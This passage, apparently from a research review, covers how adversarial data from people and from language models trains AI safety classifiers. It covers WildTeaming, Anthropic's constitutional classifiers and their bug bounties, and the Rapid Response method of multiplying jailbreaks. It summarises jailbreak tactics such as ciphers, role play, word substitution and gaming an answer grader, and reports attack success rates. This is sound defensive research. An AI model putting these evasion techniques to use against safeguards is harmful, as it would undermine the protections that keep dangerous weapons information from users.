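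Bartolo and colleagues trained their most robust model on nearly four times as many questions as the model without machine-written data, so the volume of data may explain some of its advantage. A fair test would also use a program to attack the finished models, which they didn't do.

### When people's attacks help and when they hurt

Two other studies from 2021 used only people's attacks but controlled the amounts more carefully. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers either to write questions normally or to try to fool a model, with a bonus each time they fooled it. The 741 writers all drew on the same 10,000 passages. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000.

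The researchers then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. One held ordinary questions, another held only attacks that had fooled BERT, and the third held a random sample of the attackers' questions, including those BERT had answered correctly. The table shows how often a RoBERTa model gave exactly the right answer after training on each set.

| Test | Ordinary questions | Random sample of attackers' questions | Successful attacks only |
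|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier human attacks on RoBERTa | 12.8% | 21.3% | 21.9% |
| DROP, a set built with adversarial questions | 24.4% | 38.1% | 34.1% |
| BioASQ, biomedical questions | 41.3% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| NewsQA, questions about news | 44.0% | 39.5% | 33.8% |

Training on attacks improved performance against other attacks but mostly hurt it on other data. BERT did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside test sets when trained on ordinary questions than when trained on attacks. Training on only the successful attacks gave worse results than training on a random sample of attacks.

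The bonus explains part of this, because workers noticed which questions the model answered well and stopped asking them. Among 1,130 held-out questions, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when", compared with 50 of the successful attacks. Training data made up of successful attacks therefore contained few questions about dates. Adding the original 23,100 ordinary questions back into training recovered much of the lost performance. Training on the random sample then worked slightly better than training on additional ordinary questions on BioASQ (45.7% to 43.1%), but still worse on NewsQA.

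In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when the attacks continue for much longer. Their task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a statement follows from a passage. Over 20 rounds, three groups of workers each wrote 11,000 statements about the same ten paragraphs. One group had no model to fool, the second attacked a model that never changed, and the third attacked a model that the researchers retrained after every round.

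For the first four rounds, training on ordinary statements produced the most accurate model. By round 20, the model trained on attacks against the updated target made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements. Its accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people. The test used about 980 statements that researchers had written without trying to fool any model, so the gain extended beyond attacks. Training on attacks against the fixed target also helped, but less, which fits the self-play finding that attacks on a fixed target tend to become repetitive.

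An attack cost about twice as much as an ordinary statement. Wallace and colleagues still consider the attacks better value over many rounds, because training on ordinary statements soon stopped improving accuracy. But the advantage did not extend to other passages. On two outside test sets, all three models did about as well as the model they started from.

Dinan and colleagues stopped after three rounds and Vidgen and colleagues after four. In the inference experiment, ordinary data was still ahead at that stage, so both teams' classifiers might have gained more from a longer campaign. A safety classifier also has to cover far more than the experiment's ten paragraphs, so it could need many more rounds before ordinary data falls behind.

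### What transfers to judging harm

The effects of incentives should carry over to safety classifiers, since people paid to fool one will also avoid whatever it handles correctly. Dinan and colleagues' final classifier flagged more harmless comments than the original, which shows that this is a problem for safety too. Developers can guard against it by keeping ordinary texts in the training data and adding some of the failed attacks.

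Bartolo and colleagues' filter, which relabels a question with the answer six models agree on, transfers badly to safety classifiers. The answer to each of their questions is in the passage, so models that agree on it are usually right. If six guard models agree that a disguised request is harmless, they may all have missed the harm. The filter would then label the attack as safe, and the new classifier would learn to repeat the mistake.

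### Tricks from real users, recombined by a model

In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) took jailbreak tactics from people who were using chatbots for their own purposes, then had a language model combine the tactics into new attacks.

The researchers began with two large public collections of chatbot conversations. They kept the messages that OpenAI's moderation model had flagged and that drew a harmful answer from a lightly trained chat model. They identified 35 tactics by hand in about 200 messages, and GPT-4 labelled the rest. This produced about 105,000 mentions of tactics, which they grouped into 5,688 clusters. The tactics included role play and putting a content warning before the harmful part.

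Real users' messages contained 6.3 tactics each on average. Attacks from PAIR, a program in which a language model revises its own attempts, contained 4.6, and a sample of Ganguli and colleagues' paid attacks contained 1.8. This doesn't prove that unpaid users are more inventive, because the researchers had selected the users' messages for success. A more serious problem is that the first filter excluded any harmful message that the moderation model missed, so the collection lacks the tactics that a developer of a safety classifier most wants to find.

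WildTeaming builds an attack by having a language model rewrite a plain harmful request using a few sampled tactics. Filters then discard rewrites that are off topic or no longer risky. Against GPT-4, the attacks succeeded on 79.9% of HarmBench's requests, about the same as PAIR's 78.6%. WildTeaming was better at finding several distinct attacks on the same request. Its average success rate at finding one to five distinct attacks among 30 candidates was 60.1%, compared with 44.9% for PAIR.

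Jiang and colleagues used the method to build WildJailbreak, a training set with four types of request: plain harmful, plain harmless, disguised harmful and disguised harmless. The disguised harmless requests use the same tactics as the disguised harmful ones but ask for nothing dangerous. They trained versions of a Llama 2 7B chat model on different parts of the set. The first three columns of results show the share of attacks or harmful requests that succeeded.

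| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests | WildJailbreak attacks | Known jailbreak templates | Disguised harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Older public safety data | 66.0% | 67.7% | 27.3% | 0.4% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |
| Harmful types only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| Plain types only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
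| Disguised types only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |

The model trained on harmful requests alone let through the fewest attacks, just 0.2%, but it also refused more than half of the harmless requests that looked like attacks. It had apparently learned to detect requests that look like attacks rather than requests that are harmful. Redwood's team suspected a similar fault in its own classifier.

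Training on disguised requests couldn't replace training on plain ones. The model trained only on disguised types still answered a fifth of plain harmful requests, and the one trained only on plain types failed against most disguised attacks. The models presumably also differed in how much safety data they were trained on, so small gaps between their results mean little.

Training on the older public data, which included attacks written by paid people, gave almost no protection against WildJailbreak's attacks. But the two collections differ in much more than who wrote the attacks, and the WildJailbreak test came from the same pipeline as its training data. The table is strong evidence for training on a mix of harmful and harmless requests, both plain and disguised. It doesn't separate the effects of human and machine data, because every disguised request contains people's tactics in a model's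 words.

### Guard models trained on both

Several of the same researchers built a guard classifier this way in *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024). They trained it on 86,759 items, of which about 87% were synthetic, 11% came from older sets written by annotators, and 2% were real users' messages. The disguised prompts were split almost evenly, with 15,778 harmful and 15,750 harmless.

Jailbreak success fell from 79.8% to 2.4% when WildGuard screened a chat model, and the researchers report no excessive blocking of harmless requests. They also removed parts of the training data in ablations and concluded that every component was critical. This supports using several sources, but removing one source from a large mixture doesn't show how classifiers trained separately on equal amounts of each would compare. Part of the evaluation also favoured WildGuard, because its own test set was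 drawn from the synthetic data, then relabelled by people.

More recent ablations don't settle whether training on both kinds of attack helps. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which covers guard models for agents, compares training on each of two data sources with training on both. Training on both did best on the project's own benchmarks, but by only 1 to 2 points, and the sources, labelled "gen" and "aug", don't clearly correspond to human and automated attacks. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a guard model from Roblox, trained on more than 384,000 examples from public datasets and a synthetic pipeline. As the size of that training set suggests, a gain from mixing sources may come from having more data.

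One test of existing guard models suggests that human-written data alone would leave gaps. In *NodeSyn* (2026), an unnamed guard model labeled 13.7% of human-written queries about self-harm as safe, compared with 56.4% of queries from the project's own generator. Some of the generated queries may have been mild enough that "safe" was the right label. But if most were harmful, a developer who tested this guard only on human-written queries would have greatly underestimated its false-negative rate.

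### Learning which combinations to try

WildTeaming chooses its tactics at random, which wastes most attempts against a well-defended model. Its published lists allow more than 8 trillion combinations of one request and two tactics. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the random choice with a small neural network that learns from the result of each attempt.

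In each attempt, the software draws 500 random combinations of a request and one or more tactics. The network gives each combination a score by sampling from a normal distribution:

score ~ N(*μ*, *σ*²), with *σ*² = *λ* · *g*ᵀ*U*⁻¹*g*

Here *μ* is the network's estimate of how likely the combination is to work. The vector *g* describes how the estimate changes with the network's weights, and the matrix *U* accumulates these vectors for combinations already tried. An unfamiliar combination therefore has a large *σ*² and occasionally gets a very high score, even if *μ* is low. The combination with the highest score goes to a language model, which writes the attack. Llama Guard 2 judges the target's answer, and the network updates its weights.

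The constant *λ* controls how much the program explores. The table shows 10,000 attempts against Llama 3 70B, with one tactic per attack. A higher similarity score means the successful attacks are more alike.

| Choice of combinations | Successful attempts | Distinct requests among successes | Distinct tactics among successes | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.8% | 864 | 876 | 0.262 |
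| Learned, more exploration | 15.5% | 1,321 | 1,414 | 0.265 |
| Learned, less exploration | 45.0% | 1,052 | 2,933 | 0.352 |

With more exploration, the program found nearly twice as many successful attacks as random choice without making them noticeably more alike. With less exploration, it found five times as many, but it reused each successful request about four times. This repetition could still help training, because a classifier that sees the same request presented with different tactics could learn to recognise the harm behind them. It would learn nothing, however, about harms that the program had stopped trying.

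After training against the weaker Mistral 7B, the program also succeeded in 18% to 25% of attempts against Llama 3 70B without further training, compared with 8.8% for random choice. A developer could therefore start by collecting attacks on a weak classifier, where successes are plentiful, and then use the trained program against a stronger one.

Zymet and colleagues measured the attacks but not the effect of training a defender on them. Their program also can't learn from failures that its judge, Llama Guard 2, misses. People supplied the tactics, and the program learns only where to use them.

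### Does protection against one attack carry over to others?

*HarmBench* (2024) introduced a set of test requests that many later studies use and a method that includes automated attacks in a chat model's safety training. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) calls this method Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, or R2D2. The main result reported for R2D2 was state-of-the-art robustness to GCG, a gradient search that tends to produce gibberish. This result covers only one attack, and a model could learn to resist such strings without getting better at refusing harmful requests disguised in fluent text.

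*Forewarned is Forearmed* (2025) shows that the protection can be uneven. The researchers trained three chat models on synthetic requests resembling jailbreaks and tested them against two automated attacks, TAP and ReNeLLM. TAP uses a language model to revise each attack repeatedly.

| Chat model | TAP, before and after training | ReNeLLM, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 48% → 8% | 100% → 92% |
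| Llama 3.1 | 36% → 0% | 100% → 78% |
| Llama 3.2 | 12% → 0% | 100% → 68% |

The same training stopped nearly all TAP attacks, but the other attack still worked most of the time, so a developer who tested only with TAP would have concluded that the problem was solved.

Diao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested in *SEAS* whether training a chat model against machine attacks also protects it against human ones. They trained an attacking model on attacks collected largely through crowdsourcing, then ran three rounds of self-play between it and the chat model. The success rate of stored human attacks, of the kind that Ganguli and colleagues had collected, fell from 20.4% to 2.5%. The chat model had no special safety training at the start, so almost any safety data might have produced much of that drop. The machine attacks were also modelled on human ones, which should help the protection carry over.

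The final chat model resisted the original attacker 97% of the time, but the newest attacker still succeeded in 74% of attempts, as scored by Llama Guard 2, which had also guided that attacker's training. GPT-5.6 similarly resisted GPT-Red far better than unfamiliar material. These targets were chat models, but a classifier could easily have the same problem, since it also learns from the attacks in its training data.

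### Mixing ratio and order

Few of these researchers varied the order in which a model saw the two kinds of data, and Redwood tried only one order. Bartolo and colleagues compared training on everything at once with training on machine-written questions first and human-written ones second. Training in sequence was marginally better, and they used it for their final models. It may have worked better because the last examples have the most influence, and the human-written questions had more reliable answers.

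The inference experiment suggests a different schedule, with ordinary data first and attacks later, because ordinary statements improved the model more in the early rounds. Wallace and colleagues didn't test that schedule directly, but their starting model had already trained on large public datasets, so it had seen many ordinary examples before the attacks began.

Developers also have to decide how much general data to mix in. In SEAS, the chat model trained on 2,000 pairs of safe and unsafe answers in each round, plus 7,000 general pairs in the first round and 14,000 in each of the next two. The researchers chose these amounts to preserve the model's general ability, which held up on one standard test and improved on another.

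The ratio of machine to human attacks has been studied less. Bartolo and colleagues' best model was trained on about 10 machine-written questions for every human attack. At about 60 to one, new human attackers succeeded 12.3% of the time, compared with 8.8% at the lower ratio, although the score on stored attacks hardly changed. The larger batch may have weakened what the model learned from human attacks. But its questions also came from a different set of Wikipedia passages, which could be the cause instead.

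## How do developers divide the work between people and machines in classifiers they deploy?

Developers who have published their methods mostly use language models to write the training data and people to attack the finished classifier. Anthropic has described this arrangement in the most detail. OpenAI used an early form of it in 2022, when people still did more of the work.

### OpenAI's moderation filter in 2022

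*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the classifier behind OpenAI's moderation service, which scored text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Such text was rare in real traffic, with self-harm in 0.04% of sampled prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%.

The team therefore used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose what people label next. In each round, the classifier scored a large sample of traffic, and the team picked some texts at random, some with high scores, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. In a test, about 40% of the texts chosen this way were harmful, compared with 3.4% of randomly chosen ones. But active learning does little to find harmful texts that the classifier confidently scores as safe, because labellers see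 a text that scores 0.01 only if the random sample includes it.

GPT-3 wrote more examples from templates people had designed. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures from 0 to 1 how well a classifier ranks harmful texts above harmless ones. The test texts came from real traffic.

| Training data | Hate | Self-harm | Graphic violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 public examples | 0.417 | 0.063 | 0.165 |
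| Plus 69,000 curated synthetic examples | 0.551 | 0.086 | 0.093 |
| Plus 60,000 labelled examples from real traffic | 0.843 | 0.621 | 0.443 |

The synthetic examples improved results for hate, barely improved them for self-harm and made them worse for graphic violence. Labelled real traffic helped much more in all three categories, but the test also used real traffic, which was bound to favour it. When the team added a much larger batch of synthetic text and took the labels from the prompts without checking them, the classifier got worse.

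Before each release, staff also attacked the classifier by hand. They found that it gave high hate scores to texts containing a hash sign, probably because many of its hateful examples were tweets, and to harmless phrases containing the word "black", such as one about cats. Both faults were false positives, not harmful texts that the classifier missed. The team then built synthetic examples, with help from machines, to correct them.

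A program searched for other faults, and staff worked out what its results meant. The program removed words from a text as long as the score stayed above 0.8, which left only the part the classifier was relying on. This cut the average text from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of what remained was actually unsafe. Staff examined the rest and found that the classifier sometimes reacted to punctuation, had memorised some examples and coped badly with disguised spellings.

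### Training data from written rules

In Anthropic's method, Sharma and colleagues start with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that describes forbidden and permitted content. They need no human attacks at this stage. Their chemical-weapons version forbids help with producing or dispersing certain chemicals and permits school chemistry, cooking and water purification. It also treats forgery and hacking as harmless, because this classifier is meant to block only chemical-weapons content.

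The rules become training data in four steps:

1. A language model that Anthropic trained to help with any request writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Another model filters out refusals.
3. Programs translate and paraphrase the texts, and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, often combining several changes.
4. The team adds ordinary harmless texts and trains the classifiers.

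Including data from the permitted categories improved robustness by more than 40% at a fixed limit on false positives. A classifier that distinguishes school chemistry from weapons chemistry can use a stricter threshold without exceeding that limit.

The automated attacker played a smaller part. It outlined a long conversation, filled in the details, tried it on a target and used successful attacks as examples for later ones. Many attacks counted as successful didn't get an answer to the original harmful question, and training on them made the classifiers block too much. The team then kept only attacks whose answers overlapped enough with those of an unguarded model, and balanced them with harmless questions about the same subjects, such as whether treaties ban a weapon. Together, the attacks and harmless questions generally made up less than 2% of the training samples.

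The team left this data out of one of its two main systems because the supposedly harmless questions were too close to the forbidden categories and made the labels unreliable. Most of the training data therefore came from rules and known techniques, with little from automated searches for failures.

### Two tests of two different systems

Anthropic's announcement of February 2025 reports results from two different classifiers, one attacked by people and the other tested on machine-generated prompts. Summaries of this work often merge the two results.

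| | Human bug bounty | Automated test |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 183 active participants | 10,000 generated prompts |
| Classifiers | A prototype based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A later version based on Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Forbidden subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Ordinary traffic refused | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
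| What counted | One method that answered all ten questions in enough detail | Each prompt that drew a harmful answer |
| Result | Nobody found such a method | Success fell from 86% to 4.4% |

The human result applies to a filter far too strict to deploy, and the 4.4% applies to fixed prompts that nobody revised after a failure. The generated prompts also relied on human ideas. A program combined published techniques, attacks that staff had found on prototypes, and changes such as ciphers and translations. The team held some of these techniques back from training, which made the test harder. But it also set the thresholds to catch the most prompts from its jailbreak collection within limits on false positives, which probably made the result look better.

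Participants in the bounty spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. No report contained answers to more than five questions at the full level of detail.

The best reports mostly exploited the grader, which checked answers for expected phrases. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, while others drew out answers long enough to match many of the phrases on the grader's list. Beutel and colleagues' trained attackers had exploited their judge similarly, so both people and machines find this kind of weakness. Another report, which at first seemed to succeed on all ten questions, exposed a software fault that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had stopped an answer.

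The team also replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts. About 14% succeeded against the ordinary model without classifiers and 0.5% with both classifiers, a 28-fold drop. The drop on machine-generated prompts was about 20-fold. The success rates without classifiers differ so much because the team had removed generated prompts that failed on an unguarded model, while the human set included participants' failed drafts. Classifiers trained with the later method did even better on the replayed prompts, but nobody had designed those prompts to beat them.

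### Should a partial jailbreak count?

Simon Willison, who blogs about software, objected to the bounty's goal of a universal jailbreak, one method that works on every question. He argued that a method that worked on only some questions would still reveal worrying gaps.

Sharma and colleagues chose the goal because they were worried about people without expertise, who would need reliable help with every stage of making a weapon. They illustrate this with a process of 50 steps, all of which must succeed. With full answers, each step works 95% of the time, and with half the detail, 50% of the time. If the attacker gets full answers for 60% of steps and half-detailed ones for the rest, the average chance per step is

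0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

and the chance of finishing falls by a factor of (0.95/0.77)^50, or about 36,000. The team's own simulation gives a median of about 100,000.

That figure depends heavily on allowing only one try per step. If the attacker had two independent tries at each step, the chances would rise to 94.7% with the classifiers and 99.75% without them, and the factor would shrink from 36,000 to about 13. Real attackers can often try again or look elsewhere, so Willison's objection is strong. Anthropic's later tests partly address it by also counting attacks that work on six or seven questions out of eight.

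### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of the system that guarded against chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. The classifiers held for five days, and then four individuals or teams got past them on all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* by HackerOne, which helped run the challenge.

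The successful methods included ciphers, role play and replacing dangerous words with harmless ones. None of these was new, and the automated test had also covered ciphers, so people's advantage probably came from adapting known techniques to this particular system.

Conditions favoured the attackers in two ways. They could quickly find out from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real criminal would struggle to do. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while in a real service it could have investigated users who kept triggering them. Still, a low success rate on fixed prompts was little indication that somebody would find a universal jailbreak within a week.

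Anthropic later wrote that participants in its bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak. It presumably meant the public challenge, since participants in the earlier private bounty found none.

### What people's attacks changed

Further testing by people exposed the weaknesses that led Anthropic to build the exchange classifier, which reads the request and the answer together.

Cunningham and colleagues made this fix by letting their standard input classifier read the answer as well. They gave it no special training for the new task, so the fix didn't depend on generating more training examples from the new attacks. Against the older design, people had found four universal jailbreaks, after an average of 27 hours of work. Against the exchange classifier, they found one, after 100 hours. People had discovered what information the older classifier lacked, and training it on more examples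 of the same attacks might have helped little while it still lacked that information.

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the older pair, so the team put a classifier that needed less compute in front of it. Only exchanges that the first classifier flagged as suspicious went to the second. Experts outside the bounty programme still found universal jailbreaks for this two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

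In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe. As a chat model writes, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up to get a score, which costs almost nothing because the model has already computed the numbers. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores:

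final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

On stored human attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with the separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with the classifier therefore caught more attacks, even though the probe had learned from the same kind of data. The team tested this on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attacks had never been used in training, which avoids the problem Vidgen and colleagues had with familiar annotators. The wording suggests that Anthropic trains on other participants' attacks.

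| System | Running cost, relative to the first | Ordinary traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 8.9 |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 8.8 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 5.1 |

The large reduction in compute is easy to verify, but the improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, although their own rebuilt version of the older system had a rate of only 0.073%.

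The final system's robustness is the least certain of the three. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 queries attacking it, and found one high-risk vulnerability. If it were only as robust as the first system, that many queries would have turned up one vulnerability or none about 12% of the time. The bounty's rules, its questions and the guarded chat model also changed between systems. The final system is probably more robust than the first, but one finding isn't enough to show that it is more robust than the exchange classifier.

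### Practice at other developers

Cunningham and colleagues write that OpenAI's 2025 system cards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 also describe a two-stage filter. The first stage checks only whether a conversation concerns a sensitive subject such as biology, and a classifier that uses more compute then checks for harm. Anthropic's first stage checks directly for jailbreak attempts. Attackers should find it harder to fool a subject filter by disguising their intentions, but an attacker who hides the subject itself could get past both stages.

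WildGuard and Roblox's guard model also learned largely from generated text, but developers get their attacks from different sources. WildGuard's creators started from real users' tactics, while OpenAI's GPT-Red automates the search for attacks. OpenAI used GPT-Red to harden the chat model, not a separate classifier.

### Turning one attack into a thousand

Once someone finds a new attack, a developer can use a language model to write many variations and retrain the classifier on them. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) calls this jailbreak proliferation and tests it with six published attack strategies against three chat models, each protected by the guard model Llama Guard 2.

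The procedure starts with one successful example of each strategy. A language model summarises how the example works, then writes a new attack in the same style for a different harmful goal. The researchers made 1,000 such attacks per strategy and retrained the guard on them, along with harmless messages. They set the new threshold so that the guard refused no more harmless messages than before.

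The success rate of new attacks that used the same strategies fell by 99.6%. For variants that the guard had not seen, such as the same strategy with a different cipher, it fell by 93.6%. If 500 of 1,000 attacks of each type had worked before, about two of the new attacks and about 32 of the unseen variants would still work.

The researchers also had a language model write text patterns to block the attacks. The patterns worked well against the original strategies but much less well against variants, which suggests that retraining taught the guard something more general than wording. Generating more examples of each attack greatly improved the retrained guard.

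These are impressive results from one example, but the experiment leaves out the hardest part of a real response, noticing the attack. Peng and colleagues assume that a slower check will later identify harmful answers that the guard let through. If that check misses an answer, developers have no example to generate more from. Anthropic's suggestion of watching users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers has a similar gap, because someone whose attack works the first time may never trigger them.

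The variants were also fixed in advance, so no attacker had a chance to study the retrained guard. A language model can generate variants of bad examples as easily as good ones, and Anthropic had to discard generated attacks that no longer answered the harmful question before training on the rest.

Anthropic can also respond by changing the rules. Because its training data comes from a written constitution, staff can add or clarify a category and generate new examples without collecting any by hand. The company used much the same method to correct Fable 5's excessive blocking of biology questions, so it can fix false positives as well as false negatives.

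### What a finding costs

Bounty payments give only a rough idea of what human findings cost. Anthropic paid about $95,000 in the private bounty, nearly $3,000 of it for surveys. Dividing the rest by the nine reports with answers to more than six questions gives about $10,000 per report. The public challenge paid four winners $55,000, an average of $13,750, but only one had a clearly universal jailbreak. These figures exclude computing costs and the pay of the staff who ran the programmes.

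The results are similar when measured in time, but they depend on whether one person's hours are counted or everyone's. The person who found the final system's one known high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours, while everyone together spent about 1,736 hours, 58 times as long. The 30 hours are a better guide to how long a skilled attacker might need, and the total is a better guide to how much work a developer has to pay for.

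Redwood's contractors, by comparison, needed an average of 26 minutes per success with their tool, including time spent on failed attempts. The classifiers they attacked were much weaker, and one borderline sentence counted as a success, while Anthropic's participants needed a method that worked on at least six questions. A developer with a weak classifier can therefore collect hundreds of human attacks cheaply, but one with a strong classifier may pay for months of work and get a single example. Proliferation becomes more valuable as classifiers get stronger, because each attack a human finds has to provide more of the training data.

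### Do people find new failures and machines multiply them?

Evidence from practice partly supports this division. OpenAI's staff found faults in the 2022 filter, and synthetic examples helped repair them. Peng and colleagues showed how much protection a program can derive from one known attack. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from running their system that regular human testing must accompany automated tests, because a team that relies only on synthetic tests can fit its classifier to a limited set of cases.

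At Anthropic, machines did much of their work before people attacked anything, using written rules and techniques that were already public. People then tested the classifier more than they supplied data for it. Their most useful findings led Anthropic to change what the classifier reads, and others exposed faults in the grader and the surrounding software.

Machines also found some weaknesses themselves. OpenAI's word-removing program located weaknesses for people to interpret, and GPT-Red found on its own a class of attack that human competitors also used. Other successes combined human and automated work. Some participants in Anthropic's first bounty used language models to develop their attacks, and the experts who broke the two-stage system needed automated tools.

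Developers' choices also can't show that people are better at finding new failures. Anthropic offered people thousands of dollars to study its classifiers for weeks, while the automated attacker it described in 2025 worked from prompts and a list of known techniques. A fairer comparison would give an attacker trained like GPT-Red the same questions and access as the human participants, and a similar budget.
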